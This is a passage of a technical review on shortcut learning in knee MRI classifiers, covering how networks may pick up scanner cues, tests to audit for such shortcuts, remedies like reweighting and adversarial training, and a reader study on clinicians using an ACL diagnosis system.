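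Even simple measurements can reveal which company made the scanner. In one of the datasets, the contrast-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, averaged 70 on Siemens scanners, 16 on GE and 11 on Philips, so a network could tell Siemens images from the others without learning any subtle features.

A network could probably identify the scanner just as easily from knee images, since the differences come more from the machines and their settings than from the organ. However, recognising the scanner helps a network only if the scanner is linked to the label. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease dementia assessment* reports a mutual information of 0.010 between diagnosis and scanner manufacturer, so a network would gain almost nothing by learning the manufacturer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For the two-scanner hospital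 above, with 60% and 10% tears, it would be 0.148 on the usual scale, and knowing the scanner would lower the average training error by the same amount, from 0.647 to 0.499.

Even when images clearly contain scanner information, a model may still find some of the real signal. Doran, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *“Real-world” radiomics from multi-vendor MRI*, calculated features such as shape and texture from breast tumours scanned on six types of machine. Models using these features identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.91 to 1. Models using the same features predicted whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes with an AUC of 0.673, which is within the range of earlier studies that used a single type of scanner. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because only 92 patients had complete data and the AUC varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

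### Accuracy can fall without a shortcut

Domain shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it later receives, can lower accuracy even if the model learned only genuine signs of disease. For example, a network that learned to recognise a tear at one level of contrast may miss it at another. The harm from a shortcut depends instead on whether the cue still accompanies the injury. A model that relies on the scanner may therefore keep its accuracy at a new hospital if scanner and injury are linked in the same way there.

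A useful way to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the injury is to train a network on only one make of scanner. The make is then the same for every training image, so it cannot predict the label. Two teams did this and compared results on the same make and on others. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) covers several organs and types of scan. The table shows its MRI results alongside results for Alzheimer's disease from one dataset and one network used by Kushol and colleagues.

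| Task | Training scanners | Result on the same make | Result on other makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (accuracy) | GE | 86% | 86% |
| Alzheimer's disease (accuracy) | Siemens | 88% | 79% |
| Alzheimer's disease (accuracy) | Philips | 85% | 71% |
| Prostate tumour (AUC) | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| Prostate tumour (AUC) | All except Siemens | 0.692 | 0.657 |
| Breast cancer stage (AUC) | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 |
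| Breast cancer stage (AUC) | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 |

The performance of the network trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines fell to chance level on scans from other manufacturers' machines, as the SpurBreast network's did in its test. The prostate network could not have used the manufacturer as a shortcut, because all its training scans came from one manufacturer. It could still have used differences between hospitals or between Siemens scanner models as cues, and the patients may have differed too, so the drop in performance alone is not enough to identify the cause.

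The loss also depends on which make of scanner the network was trained on. The Alzheimer's disease network trained on GE scans lost nothing on the other makes, while the one trained on Philips scans lost 14 points. Guo and colleagues found that AUC fell more for MRI than for other types of scan, by an average of 0.097, compared with 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. They suggest that the fall is smallest for CT because its images are more standardised.

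How the images look seems to matter more than which hospital they come from. In *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) trained a network to rate shrinkage in a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects. It did well on outside scans made with similar protocols but substantially worse on clinical scans with visibly different contrast. Training it on scans from more machines and protocols improved its results on unfamiliar images.

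### How much evidence is there for joints?

Very few studies directly show a musculoskeletal MRI model learning the scanner instead of the injury. Many studies report that a knee classifier lost accuracy elsewhere, but they rarely test whether it had relied on the scanner. The closest evidence comes from knee X-rays.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on a deliberately absurd task: predicting from Osteoarthritis Initiative knee X-rays whether a person avoided beer or refried beans. The networks appeared to succeed, although neither habit should be visible on a knee X-ray. Healthcare in Europe reports that the researchers also found that a network could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

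InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* lists differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site among the cues the networks likely used. Diet varies between regions and groups of people, so a network that can identify the clinic can predict what someone eats better than chance. The researchers tried to remove these cues but had little success, because the networks learned others. This is strong evidence that knee X-rays contain usable information about where and when they were taken. It is weaker evidence about injury classifiers, because a torn ligament gives a network a real sign to learn and eating beans does not.

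An example from hand X-rays is less convincing. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* describes a network that estimated children's bone age, trained on data in which the boys were on average 16 months older than the girls. The network tended to give girls higher ages than boys, and the paper attributes this to confounding by sex. But a network that used sex as a shortcut should have given girls lower ages. Girls' bones mature earlier, so a network that did not use sex would make the same error.

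The ACL model trained on the Osteoarthritis Initiative learned from images taken on four identical scanners, so it could not have used the scanner's make or field strength as a shortcut. It could at most have learned small differences between the four machines. Unfamiliar images, different labels and different patients probably explain most of the accuracy it lost when tested elsewhere.

MRNet had more opportunity to learn a shortcut, because its training images came from both 1.5 T and 3 T scanners. If Stanford scanned more of its acute injuries on the stronger machines, field strength would have predicted a tear. The published accuracy figures don't show whether Stanford did this, so it would have to be checked in the scan archive.

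The German model for 23 conditions was trained on images from Philips and Siemens scanners, so it could have used differences between the two makes. But it detected ACL tears equally well in Aachen, where every scanner was a Philips. A model that relied heavily on those differences would probably have done worse there.

### Does learned image reconstruction add a new cue?

Deep-learning reconstruction changes an image's noise and sharpness, the kinds of features that already distinguish scanners. Doran and colleagues list this reconstruction among the factors whose effect on a model nobody can estimate in advance. Other processing steps can matter too. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) attributes shortcut learning to a routine step in which software removes the skull from a brain scan.

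Learned reconstruction is already part of routine knee MRI in some hospitals. Hahnfeldt, Terzis and colleagues (2025), in *Is a 3-Minute Knee MRI Protocol Sufficient for Daily Clinical Practice?*, describe a commercial Philips version as the clinical standard at their hospital in Cologne. They compared it with a newer prototype that works from less detailed measurements and cuts the scan from 11 minutes to under four. In 20 volunteers, the prototype's images had a significantly higher signal-to-noise ratio in bone. Readers found 24 of 40 abnormalities on these images and 26 on the standard ones.

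The researchers did not test a classifier, so their study does not show whether a network could recognise the reconstruction method or would rely on it. Recognition seems likely, given the difference in noise. For a network to rely on the method, the method would again have to be linked with the injury. A hospital might, for example, reserve the short scan for patients in severe pain, who would find eleven minutes difficult. The texture of the reconstruction would then be associated with acute injuries. If a hospital used one method for everybody, there would be no link for a network to learn. Reconstruction software might even weaken existing shortcuts if it removed the noise that distinguishes one scanner from another.

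Hospitals used to change the look of their images mainly by buying a scanner or rewriting a protocol. Now a software update can change it, even though the magnet and sequence names stay the same. A classifier that had learned to associate the old texture with torn ligaments would lose that cue as soon as the update was installed.

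## How can a shortcut be found and reduced before clinical use?

Developers can look for a shortcut before a system reaches patients, but few of them do. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies of medical images neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him.)

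No single test is enough to show whether a network uses a shortcut, because each addresses a narrower question. A sensible audit starts with the easiest tests, which need only the scan records, then moves on to those that need the network's internal values, new scans or altered images. In the earlier example of a hospital with two scanners, 600 of 1,000 knees scanned on scanner A have a torn ACL, compared with 100 of 1,000 on scanner B. The network combines the scanner with a real sign of injury that is present in 80% of knees with a tear and 20% of those without.

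### Predict the injury without the image

Every MRI file has a header of DICOM metadata that lists the manufacturer, field strength, echo time and other settings. The auditor trains a small model to predict the injury from these fields alone and tests it on new patients. In the two-scanner hospital, predicting the injury from the scanner's name alone gives an AUC of 0.775. An image classifier with an AUC of 0.80 on the same patients could get nearly all of its performance from recognizing the scanner.

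A high score shows only that a shortcut is available, since this test doesn't examine the classifier. A score near 0.5 is more useful, because the network is unlikely to learn to rely on settings that don't predict the injury in the training data. The small model should be able to combine settings, as a decision tree does, because field strength might predict nothing alone but a lot together with the protocol.

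The header also has gaps. Metadata in large archives is often incomplete, inconsistent or entered by hand (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026, *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*). Auditors should therefore add any other information the hospital has about the scan, such as its date and the department that ordered it.

### Predict the scanner from the embedding

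An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent an image, such as MRNet's 256 pooled features for each plane. The auditor leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small model, called a probe, to identify the scanner from the embedding.

When scanner and injury are linked, a probe can predict the scanner from the injury alone, so a high score doesn't prove that the embedding encodes the scanner separately. Suppose 60% of knees imaged on scanner A and 10% of those imaged on scanner B have a torn ACL, and the embedding identifies every tear but contains no other information about the scanner. A probe that guesses "scanner A" for every torn knee would still reach an AUC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.75. The auditor should therefore run the probe separately on torn and intact knees, which in this example would give an AUC of 0.5 in both groups.

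Even a sound probe result doesn't show that the classifier uses the scanner. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, with patients' sex as the cue. They trained networks on 10,000 chest X-rays to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In one training set, 99.5% of the images came from women with an effusion or men without one. In another, they balanced sex and disease.

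A probe recovered sex from the first network's embedding with an AUC of 0.924 and from the balanced network's with an AUC of 0.909, so the two embeddings contained almost the same amount of information about sex. But the networks used that information very differently, and the first was far less accurate for its worst-served group of patients, classifying only 26% of them correctly. With another network design, the AUCs differed more (0.877 against 0.758), so a probe's result can still be a warning.

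### ShortKit-ML: several probes at once

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, put more than 20 detection methods into one free software package. Its starting point is the condition

$$I(E; A \mid Y) > 0,$$

where $E$ is the embedding, $Y$ the diagnosis, $A$ an attribute such as sex or scanner, and $I$ the mutual information. The condition holds if the embedding contains information about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis already gives, which is also the reason for probing torn and intact knees separately. Some of the methods are probes, some check whether patients with the same attribute cluster together, and others compare errors between groups. The package counts how many methods raise an alarm.

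Cajas and colleagues tested the package on data where they knew the right answer. They generated random embeddings for two groups and shifted a few of the values in one group relative to the other. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, 5 of 12 methods raised an alarm, and with 0.8 or more, 8 did. Three methods raised an alarm every time, even when there was no shift. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms but missed the smallest shift.

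On chest X-rays from two public collections, between 5 and 8 of 13 methods detected sex, age or race in the embeddings. Without the three unreliable methods, the count falls to between 2 and 5 of 10. Even this may be too high, because a fourth method, based on frequencies, also gave constant false alarms once the random embeddings had 512 numbers, and one of the chest X-ray networks produces 768. If that method is left out too, only one clustering test detects race in that network's embeddings of the second collection.

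Probes detected sex in most of the networks but never detected race, which other methods flagged. Cajas and colleagues suggest that race may be encoded less directly, in a way that a simple probe misses. An auditor who finds no scanner information with a simple probe should therefore try a more flexible one before concluding that the embedding contains none.

The tests on real images covered only patient traits in chest X-rays and face photographs, so they don't show how well the package would detect a scanner-related shortcut in knee MRI.

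### Compare accuracy within scanners and across them

To test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, an auditor has to examine its outputs. The simplest test is to calculate sensitivity, specificity and AUC separately for each scanner and protocol. When every knee in a group comes from the same scanner, the classifier cannot use the scanner to rank them. The auditor can then change the mix of knees so that scanner and injury are unrelated, or so that their association is reversed. The table shows how the network in the two-scanner hospital would perform at a threshold of 0.5.

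| Test set | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's usual mix | 0.89 | 69% | 94% |
| Scanner A only | 0.80 | 80% | 80% |
| Scanner B only | 0.80 | 0% | 100% |
| Same share of tears on both scanners | 0.80 | 40% | 90% |
| Link reversed, with most tears on scanner B | 0.71 | 11% | 86% |

The AUC is 0.80 on either scanner alone but 0.89 when the data are pooled. The difference comes from pairs of knees scanned on different machines. The AUC on scanner B looks acceptable even though the network misses every tear there, so the auditor has to check sensitivity at the threshold that doctors will use.

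A gap between the pooled and separate AUCs can arise even when the model uses no shortcut. In this hospital, 59% of all pairs match a torn knee from scanner A with an intact knee from scanner B. If the intact knees on scanner A come from the emergency department and are often swollen or sprained, those on scanner B will look healthier, which makes the cross-scanner pairs easier even for a classifier that ignores scanner differences. Matching the knees for age, recent injury and severity reduces this problem.

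Small groups also make the test less precise. With 100 torn knees and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and with 20 it is about 18. Balancing the groups by scanner leaves other cues, such as the number of slices, unless the auditor balances those too. Developers can practise on the SpurBreast scans, which contain a known shortcut.

### Scan the same knee on two machines

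When two scanners are used on different patients, the scores may differ because of the patients as well as the scanners. Scanning the same people on both machines removes the differences between patients. In the example, a knee with the sign of injury would score 86% on scanner A and 31% on scanner B, while a knee without the sign would score 27% on scanner A and 3% on scanner B.

The size of the change is a clue to its cause. In both cases, moving from scanner B to scanner A multiplies the odds of a tear by 13.5. That is also the ratio between the actual odds of a tear on the two scanners:

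$$\frac{600/400}{100/900} = 13.5.$$

A shift of about this size in this direction suggests that the network has learned the hospital's referral pattern. An unrelated shift more likely means that the network performs poorly on one scanner's images. Neither shift proves the cause, but either would make a patient's result depend on which scanner was used.

The auditor also needs to scan some people twice on the same machine, because a slight change in knee position can change the score too. Healthy volunteers are easy to recruit, but scanning them can reveal only false alarms. Testing whether a scanner makes the network miss tears requires patients with known tears who agree to a second scan soon after the first.

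### Hide the joint

The auditor covers the joint with a plain patch in every test image and runs the classifier again. If the classifier still separates torn from intact knees, it must be using something outside the patch. That could be the scanner's noise, but it could also be an effect of the injury, such as fluid above the kneecap or bruised bone.

The patch must have the same size and position in every image. If someone fits it to each knee by hand, a swollen knee gets a larger patch, and the patch's size becomes a new cue. A fall to an AUC of 0.5 does not rule out a shortcut, because the network was not trained on images with blank patches and may fail for that reason alone.

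Training a new network on the covered images avoids this problem, but it shows only which cues are available, not which ones the original network used. A stricter version keeps only a corner of each image that contains air and no anatomy. If a network can predict ACL tears from those corners in new patients, the images must contain a cue unrelated to the knee.

Many developers crop images tightly around the ligament. This removes side markers and any screws outside the crop, but noise, sharpness and contrast still affect the pixels inside it.

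A hospital that buys a finished product can test it within individual scanners, on two machines and with the joint hidden, because these tests require only the product's output. It can repeat them when monitoring the product after installation. Testing the embedding requires the vendor's cooperation.

### What a heat map shows

Many papers include a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image with the most influence on the network's answer. A common method, Grad-CAM, uses the feature maps from one of the network's last layers. If $F^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $s$ is the score for an injury and $N$ is the number of positions, then

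$$M_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k a_k F^k_{ij}\right), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial F^k_{ij}}.$$

The weight $a_k$ measures how much the score would rise if feature $k$ became stronger. The map is bright where features that raise the score are active, and the maximum discards any evidence against an injury. Software then stretches the map to the size of the image. MRNet's feature maps have 7 × 7 positions for an image of 256 × 256 pixels, so each position covers a square about 37 pixels wide. A map this coarse can point to the middle of the knee but cannot outline a tear.

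Heat maps work well for a shortcut in one place, such as a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but they can miss a cue that covers the whole image. Suppose the ligament adds 1 to a knee's score at one of the map's 49 positions, and the scanner's noise adds 0.05 at every position. The map will be 21 times brighter at the ligament than anywhere else, and a reader will conclude that the network is using the right structure. But the noise adds 2.45 in total, which is 71% of the score.

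A heat map also shows only where the influential pixels are. If one scanner makes every ligament brighter and the network responds to that brightness, the map will still highlight the ligament. A map centred on the joint is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises the injury.

### OSCAR: comparing heat maps from three networks

Achara and colleagues developed their earlier ranking of brain regions into OSCAR, a statistical test meant to replace inspecting individual heat maps. It uses three networks: the one being audited, a second that predicts the suspected cue, and a third that makes the same diagnosis as the first but is trained on data balanced for the cue. For a knee classifier, the second network would identify the scanner, and the third would learn to detect ACL tears from data with the same proportion of tears on every scanner.

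For every test image, the software makes a heat map from each network and divides the map into regions. It ranks the regions by average brightness, then takes each region's median rank across all images to get one ranking per network. If the audited network relies on the cue, its ranking should resemble the cue network's.

Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because any network may concentrate on the middle of the picture. OSCAR allows for this with a partial correlation. Let $r_{TC}$ be the correlation between the audited network and the cue network, $r_{TB}$ that between the audited and balanced networks, and $r_{CB}$ that between the cue and balanced networks. The partial correlation is

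$$r_{TC \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TC} - r_{TB}\, r_{CB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{CB}^2)}}.$$

Correlations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, in that order, give a result of 0.58. This measures how similar the two networks are after removing what both share with the balanced network.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain MRI, using training data that strongly linked sex to the label. The partial correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 for faces and from 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, and was 0.89 for brain MRI, where the networks were trained to detect Alzheimer's disease. It fell as the researchers added more training images that broke the link. For chest X-rays, the ordinary correlation $r_{TC}$ hardly changed, so an auditor using it alone would have missed the difference.

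The researchers also tried to correct the networks by reducing the influence of the suspect regions. With one network design, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% for faces but only from 26% to 30% for chest X-rays. With the other design, that group's accuracy fell slightly for chest X-rays. Signs of sex seem to be spread widely over a chest X-ray, so reducing the influence of one region achieves little.

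Scanner noise may be spread even more evenly, and ranking regions reveals little if they all contribute equally. OSCAR also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same anatomy in every image, so software would first have to align the knees across images. An alternative is to examine the network's layers, which does not require the cue to have a location. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* describes how to identify the layers in which a shortcut appears. The method uses prediction depth, a measure of how early in the network the answer for an image settles.

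### Breaking the link in the training data

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the mix of injuries is the same for every scanner. A hospital could randomly assign patients to its scanners for a few months, if each scanner is suitable for the examination. With existing data, developers can discard scans until the mix is equal. In the two-scanner hospital, they could keep 400 torn and 400 intact knees from scanner A and 100 of each from scanner B. That would remove the link between scanner and injury, but it would also remove half of the data.

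Reweighting keeps all the scans and changes how much each one counts in training. For label $y$ and scanner $s$, the weight is

$$w(y,s) = \frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}.$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if injury and scanner were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data.

| Group | Knees | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn, scanner A | 600 | 0.58 | 350 |
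| Torn, scanner B | 100 | 3.50 | 350 |
| Intact, scanner A | 400 | 1.63 | 650 |
| Intact, scanner B | 900 | 0.72 | 650 |

After weighting, 35% of the knees on each scanner are torn, so the scanner no longer predicts the injury. However, 100 knees now provide half of the evidence about tears, so any label errors among them have more influence. By a standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 700 torn knees carry about as much information as 343 equally weighted ones. If scanner B had no torn knees, weighting would not work, and the developers would have to collect more scans.

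### Making the network less sensitive to appearance

Developers can also randomly vary the brightness and contrast of training images, so that a particular brightness or contrast is no longer a reliable cue. This technique, called intensity augmentation, helps against both shortcuts and domain shift.

The clearest knee example concerns domain shift. In *Improving Generalization in MRI-Based Deep Learning Models for Total Knee Replacement Prediction*, Karami (2025) trained networks to predict who would later have a knee replaced. The data covered up to 353 pairs of people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, matched for age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index. One person in each pair later had a replacement, and the other had none during nine years of follow-up.

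The networks learned from fat-suppressed turbo spin-echo images. Karami then tested them on turbo spin-echo and 3D DESS images of the same test patients. The baseline network's AUC was 0.78 on turbo spin-echo images and 0.59 on 3D DESS images, where it predicted "no replacement" for nearly everybody. Both types of image were available for every participant, so the sequence gave no clue to the outcome and was not a shortcut.

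Karami tried three changes. The first augmentation step passes an image $I$ through a small network with random weights, which produces a distorted version $I_{\text{net}}$, and mixes the two:

$$I_{\text{aug}} = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\, I_{\text{net}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The versions of an image differ in brightness and texture, but the shapes in them stay mostly the same. A contrastive loss then trains the network to give similar embeddings to different versions of one image and to patients with the same outcome, and to keep the embeddings of patients with different outcomes apart.

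The remaining change was to replace batch normalisation with instance normalisation. Both subtract a mean $\mu$ from the values in a feature map and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$. Once training is over, batch normalisation uses averages stored from the training images, while instance normalisation calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from each scan. If a new sequence turns every value $v$ into $av+b$, with $a$ positive, instance normalisation cancels the change:

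$$\frac{(av+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

With a stored mean of 10 and standard deviation of 2, batch normalisation turns a value of 12 into 1. If the new sequence doubles all the values, batch normalisation turns the resulting 24 into 7. Instance normalisation still gives 1 because it uses each image's own mean and standard deviation, which also double. However, instance normalisation cannot cancel a change in which one tissue becomes brighter and another darker.

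| Version | AUC, familiar sequence | AUC, new sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.778 | 0.593 |
| Augmentation | 0.758 | 0.662 |
| Augmentation and contrastive loss | 0.809 | 0.704 |
| Instance normalisation alone | 0.820 | 0.780 |
| All three changes | 0.807 | 0.781 |

All three changes together brought the AUC on the new sequence back to 0.78. Instance normalisation alone did just as well, but the combination gave steadier results across the seven rounds of testing.

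This result comes from a change of sequence within one research cohort, with every scan made at 3 T, so it does not show that the same changes would restore accuracy at another hospital. Karami also used unlabelled images of the new sequence to choose between versions of each network. A hospital could easily supply such images, but using them meant that the new sequence had already influenced which version was chosen.

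Strong augmentation can remove signs of the injury that a model is being trained to detect. If a distortion dims the thin bright line of a meniscal tear, the image loses the evidence of the tear but is still labeled "torn". Developers should check samples of the altered images before using them.

### Training against a scanner detector

Adversarial training tries to remove scanner information from the embedding itself. The network has an encoder that produces the embedding, one small part that predicts the injury from it, and another that predicts the scanner. In the form given by *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, the objective is

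$$\min_{\theta,\,\psi_1}\ \max_{\psi_2}\ \Big[L_{\text{injury}}(\theta,\psi_1) - \lambda\, L_{\text{scanner}}(\theta,\psi_2)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights, $\psi_1$ for those of the injury predictor and $\psi_2$ for those of the scanner predictor. Each $L$ is the usual prediction error. The scanner error has a minus sign, so the scanner predictor maximises the expression by making that error small. The encoder minimises the expression by keeping the injury error low and the scanner error high. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the scanner error, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

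The program trains all the parts together. When the correction from the scanner predictor reaches the encoder, the program reverses its sign, so the correction makes the scanner harder to recognise instead of easier. With equal numbers of scans from two machines, a predictor that can only guess has an average error of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and the encoder's training is meant to raise the scanner predictor's error to that level.

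A high error in predicting the scanner can also mean that the predictor was too simple or did not adapt quickly enough as the embedding changed during training. The developers should therefore train a new probe to predict the scanner from the final embedding.

### Disentanglement and the 2026 benchmark

Disentanglement keeps the scanner information but stores it separately. The encoder produces an embedding in two parts, $z_1$ for the injury and $z_2$ for the scanner, and the objective adds a penalty for any dependence between them:

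$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{injury}}(z_1) + L_{\text{scanner}}(z_2)\big) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2).$$

One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent. Another is mutual information, which an additional network has to estimate. After training, the system diagnoses from $z_1$ alone.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares these methods on three image collections: chest X-rays, retinal scans and handwritten digits. The X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion, and the cue was the patient's sex. The retinal task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the cue was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of detail to imitate differences in image acquisition. The cue predicted the label in 95% of the training images. The reversed test contained mostly the combinations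 of cue and label that had been rare in training.

The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the part of the embedding used for diagnosis. The ideal is 50%.

| Method | Chest, balanced test (AUC) | Chest, reversed test (AUC) | Retina, reversed test (AUC) | Sex recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
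| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

Rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations during training, produced most of the improvement on chest X-rays. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85, well within the spread between training runs. Distance correlation helped more on the retinal scans, where the cue was closer to a scanner effect. The mutual-information method did about as well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

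The network without a remedy had an AUC of 0.79 on both the balanced chest test and the collection's ordinary test set. An auditor who compared only those two results would have missed the shortcut, which the reversed test revealed.

The remedies helped most when the link was very strong. The link in the two-scanner hospital corresponds to about 79% on the benchmark's scale. At that strength, several remedies already helped with chest X-rays, but none clearly helped with digits or retinal scans. A developer with a moderate link may therefore gain little from a complicated method and should try rebalancing first.

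The benchmark used embeddings of only four numbers and one known cue, which was labelled for every image. A knee dataset may contain several cues that nobody has recorded, and according to the paper, a network can switch to another shortcut when developers block the first. None of the paper's experiments used MRI or real differences between scanners.

### Making the images look alike

Harmonisation changes the images before the classifier receives them. Avci and colleagues built a system for brain MRI that separates each scan into a map of the anatomy and a code for its contrast. It can then combine one scan's anatomy with another's contrast, so that images from different sites look as if they came from the same machine.

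Researchers tested the harmonisation method on people scanned at several sites. A classifier identified the site of 79% of the scans before harmonisation and 42% afterwards. The average error of a model that estimated age from the brain images went from 8.80 to 8.89 years. Harmonisation had therefore removed much of the site information but almost none of the age information.

The benefit for diagnosis is less certain. Avci and colleagues trained a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on Siemens scans and tested it on GE scans. Balanced accuracy was 60% with the original images and 65% with the anatomical maps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

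Harmonisation can also damage the signs of disease. Avci and colleagues trained a program on images from one site to outline small bright lesions in the brain's white matter, then tested it on images from other sites. Their own harmonisation method mostly preserved or improved the program's accuracy, but two other methods substantially reduced it in several tests, and one of these often blurred the images too much. In a knee, that much smoothing could erase a thin meniscal tear, so developers should check harmonised images against arthroscopy or expert readings before training on them.

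### Can removing the scanner also remove the injury?

If sicker patients go to a particular scanner, the signs of their disease also predict the scanner. A method that removes all information related to the scanner will then remove some information about the disease.

The adversarial objective shows that this objection is correct. In the two-scanner hospital, an encoder with perfect knowledge of the ACL has an injury error of 0. But the scanner predictor can use that knowledge, which lowers its error from 0.693 to 0.545. An encoder that discards everything has an injury error of 0.647 and leaves the scanner error at 0.693. The objective prefers the useless encoder if

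$$0.647 - 0.693\lambda < 0 - 0.545\lambda, \qquad \text{that is, if } \lambda > 4.4.$$

Smaller values of $\lambda$ can still lead the encoder to discard part of the real sign. Disentanglement has the same problem. If tears and scanners are correlated in the training data, the injury and scanner parts of the embedding cannot be independent if both are accurate.

The solution is to remove only the scanner information that the injury does not explain. Before adversarial training or disentanglement, developers can reweight the data so that knowing whether a knee has a tear no longer helps to identify the scanner. They can also train the scanner predictor separately on torn and intact knees. The benchmark results fit this reasoning. On chest X-rays, adversarial training alone got worse once the link exceeded 90%, but stayed stable up to 98% with rebalancing. Distance correlation barely helped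 there until the researchers added rebalancing.

Rebalancing by a yes-or-no tear label can still leave severity linked to the scanner. If scanner A receives most of the complete tears and scanner B most of the partial ones, the method may suppress the signs that distinguish them. Developers then need to balance by severity too, which requires labels that many datasets lack.

Accuracy can fall even when the method works as intended. In the two-scanner hospital, it falls from 85% to 80%, although the network can now find tears on scanner B. The loss matters less if the doctor already knows that the patient came from the emergency department.

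Developers can check whether a remedy has removed more than the shortcut by comparing the AUC within each scanner before and after. In the example, the within-scanner AUC should stay at 0.80 on both machines while the pooled AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.80. If the within-scanner AUC falls too, the remedy has removed part of the network's ability to recognise the injury.

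## Does a clinician reading with the system catch its errors?

Testing and retraining reduce a classifier's errors but don't eliminate them, so hospitals rely on a clinician to catch the rest. In the most detailed experiment on knee MRI, clinicians using a system reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of the readings where its output was wrong. Without the system, they had been right about three-quarters of the time on the same knees. The difference suggests automation bias, in which people accept a system's wrong output where their own judgement would have been right. The clinicians still made far fewer errors overall with the system, because its output was usually right.

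### Four ways to divide the work

Most experiments test concurrent reading, in which the output is on the screen while the clinician looks at the images. In second-reader use, the clinician records an opinion before seeing the output and may then revise that opinion. Triage software changes only the order of the waiting list, putting suspected injuries first, and a radiologist still reads every examination. In autonomous reporting, the software issues the result without a radiologist looking at the images. Proposals for this usually cover only examinations that are very likely to be normal.

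A radiologist can still find a tear that triage software misses, though the patient waits longer. If autonomous software misses one, nobody finds it until the patient returns with symptoms. In the other two arrangements, the clinician has to disagree with the output to catch the error. The categories can overlap, since a radiologist who notices a triage score before opening the images is in effect reading concurrently.

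There is much less evidence on triage and autonomous reporting. Vuskov and colleagues cite a prospective evaluation of software that triages CT scans for bleeding in the brain as a sign that specialists may not benefit from such help.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

A team at Peking University Third Hospital ran the knee experiment and published it in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2023. The 40 participants came from 20 hospitals and were sports-medicine experts, sports-medicine trainees and orthopaedic doctors without sports-medicine training. Each judged the ACL in the same 200 examinations twice, once with the system and once without, with a 14-day break between rounds. The team randomly assigned the order, so practice could not consistently favour reading with or without the system. They took the correct answer from surgery for patients who had it,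 and from a panel of two senior surgeons and a radiologist for the rest.

The system displayed a diagnosis and a confidence figure, which showed how often its diagnoses in the same score range had been correct in an earlier test on 2,273 examinations. Participants could also read the patient's history. Before the participants started, the researchers showed them examples of correct and incorrect outputs and warned them not to rely on the system when its confidence was low.

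| Group | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Corrections per person | Misleading events per person | Seconds per examination, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 8.8, 8.4 |
| 16 trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 | 14.9, 10.3 |
| 15 other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 | 16.1, 8.9 |
| All 40 | 87.2% | 96.4% | 20.8 | 3.3 | 14.0, 9.4 |

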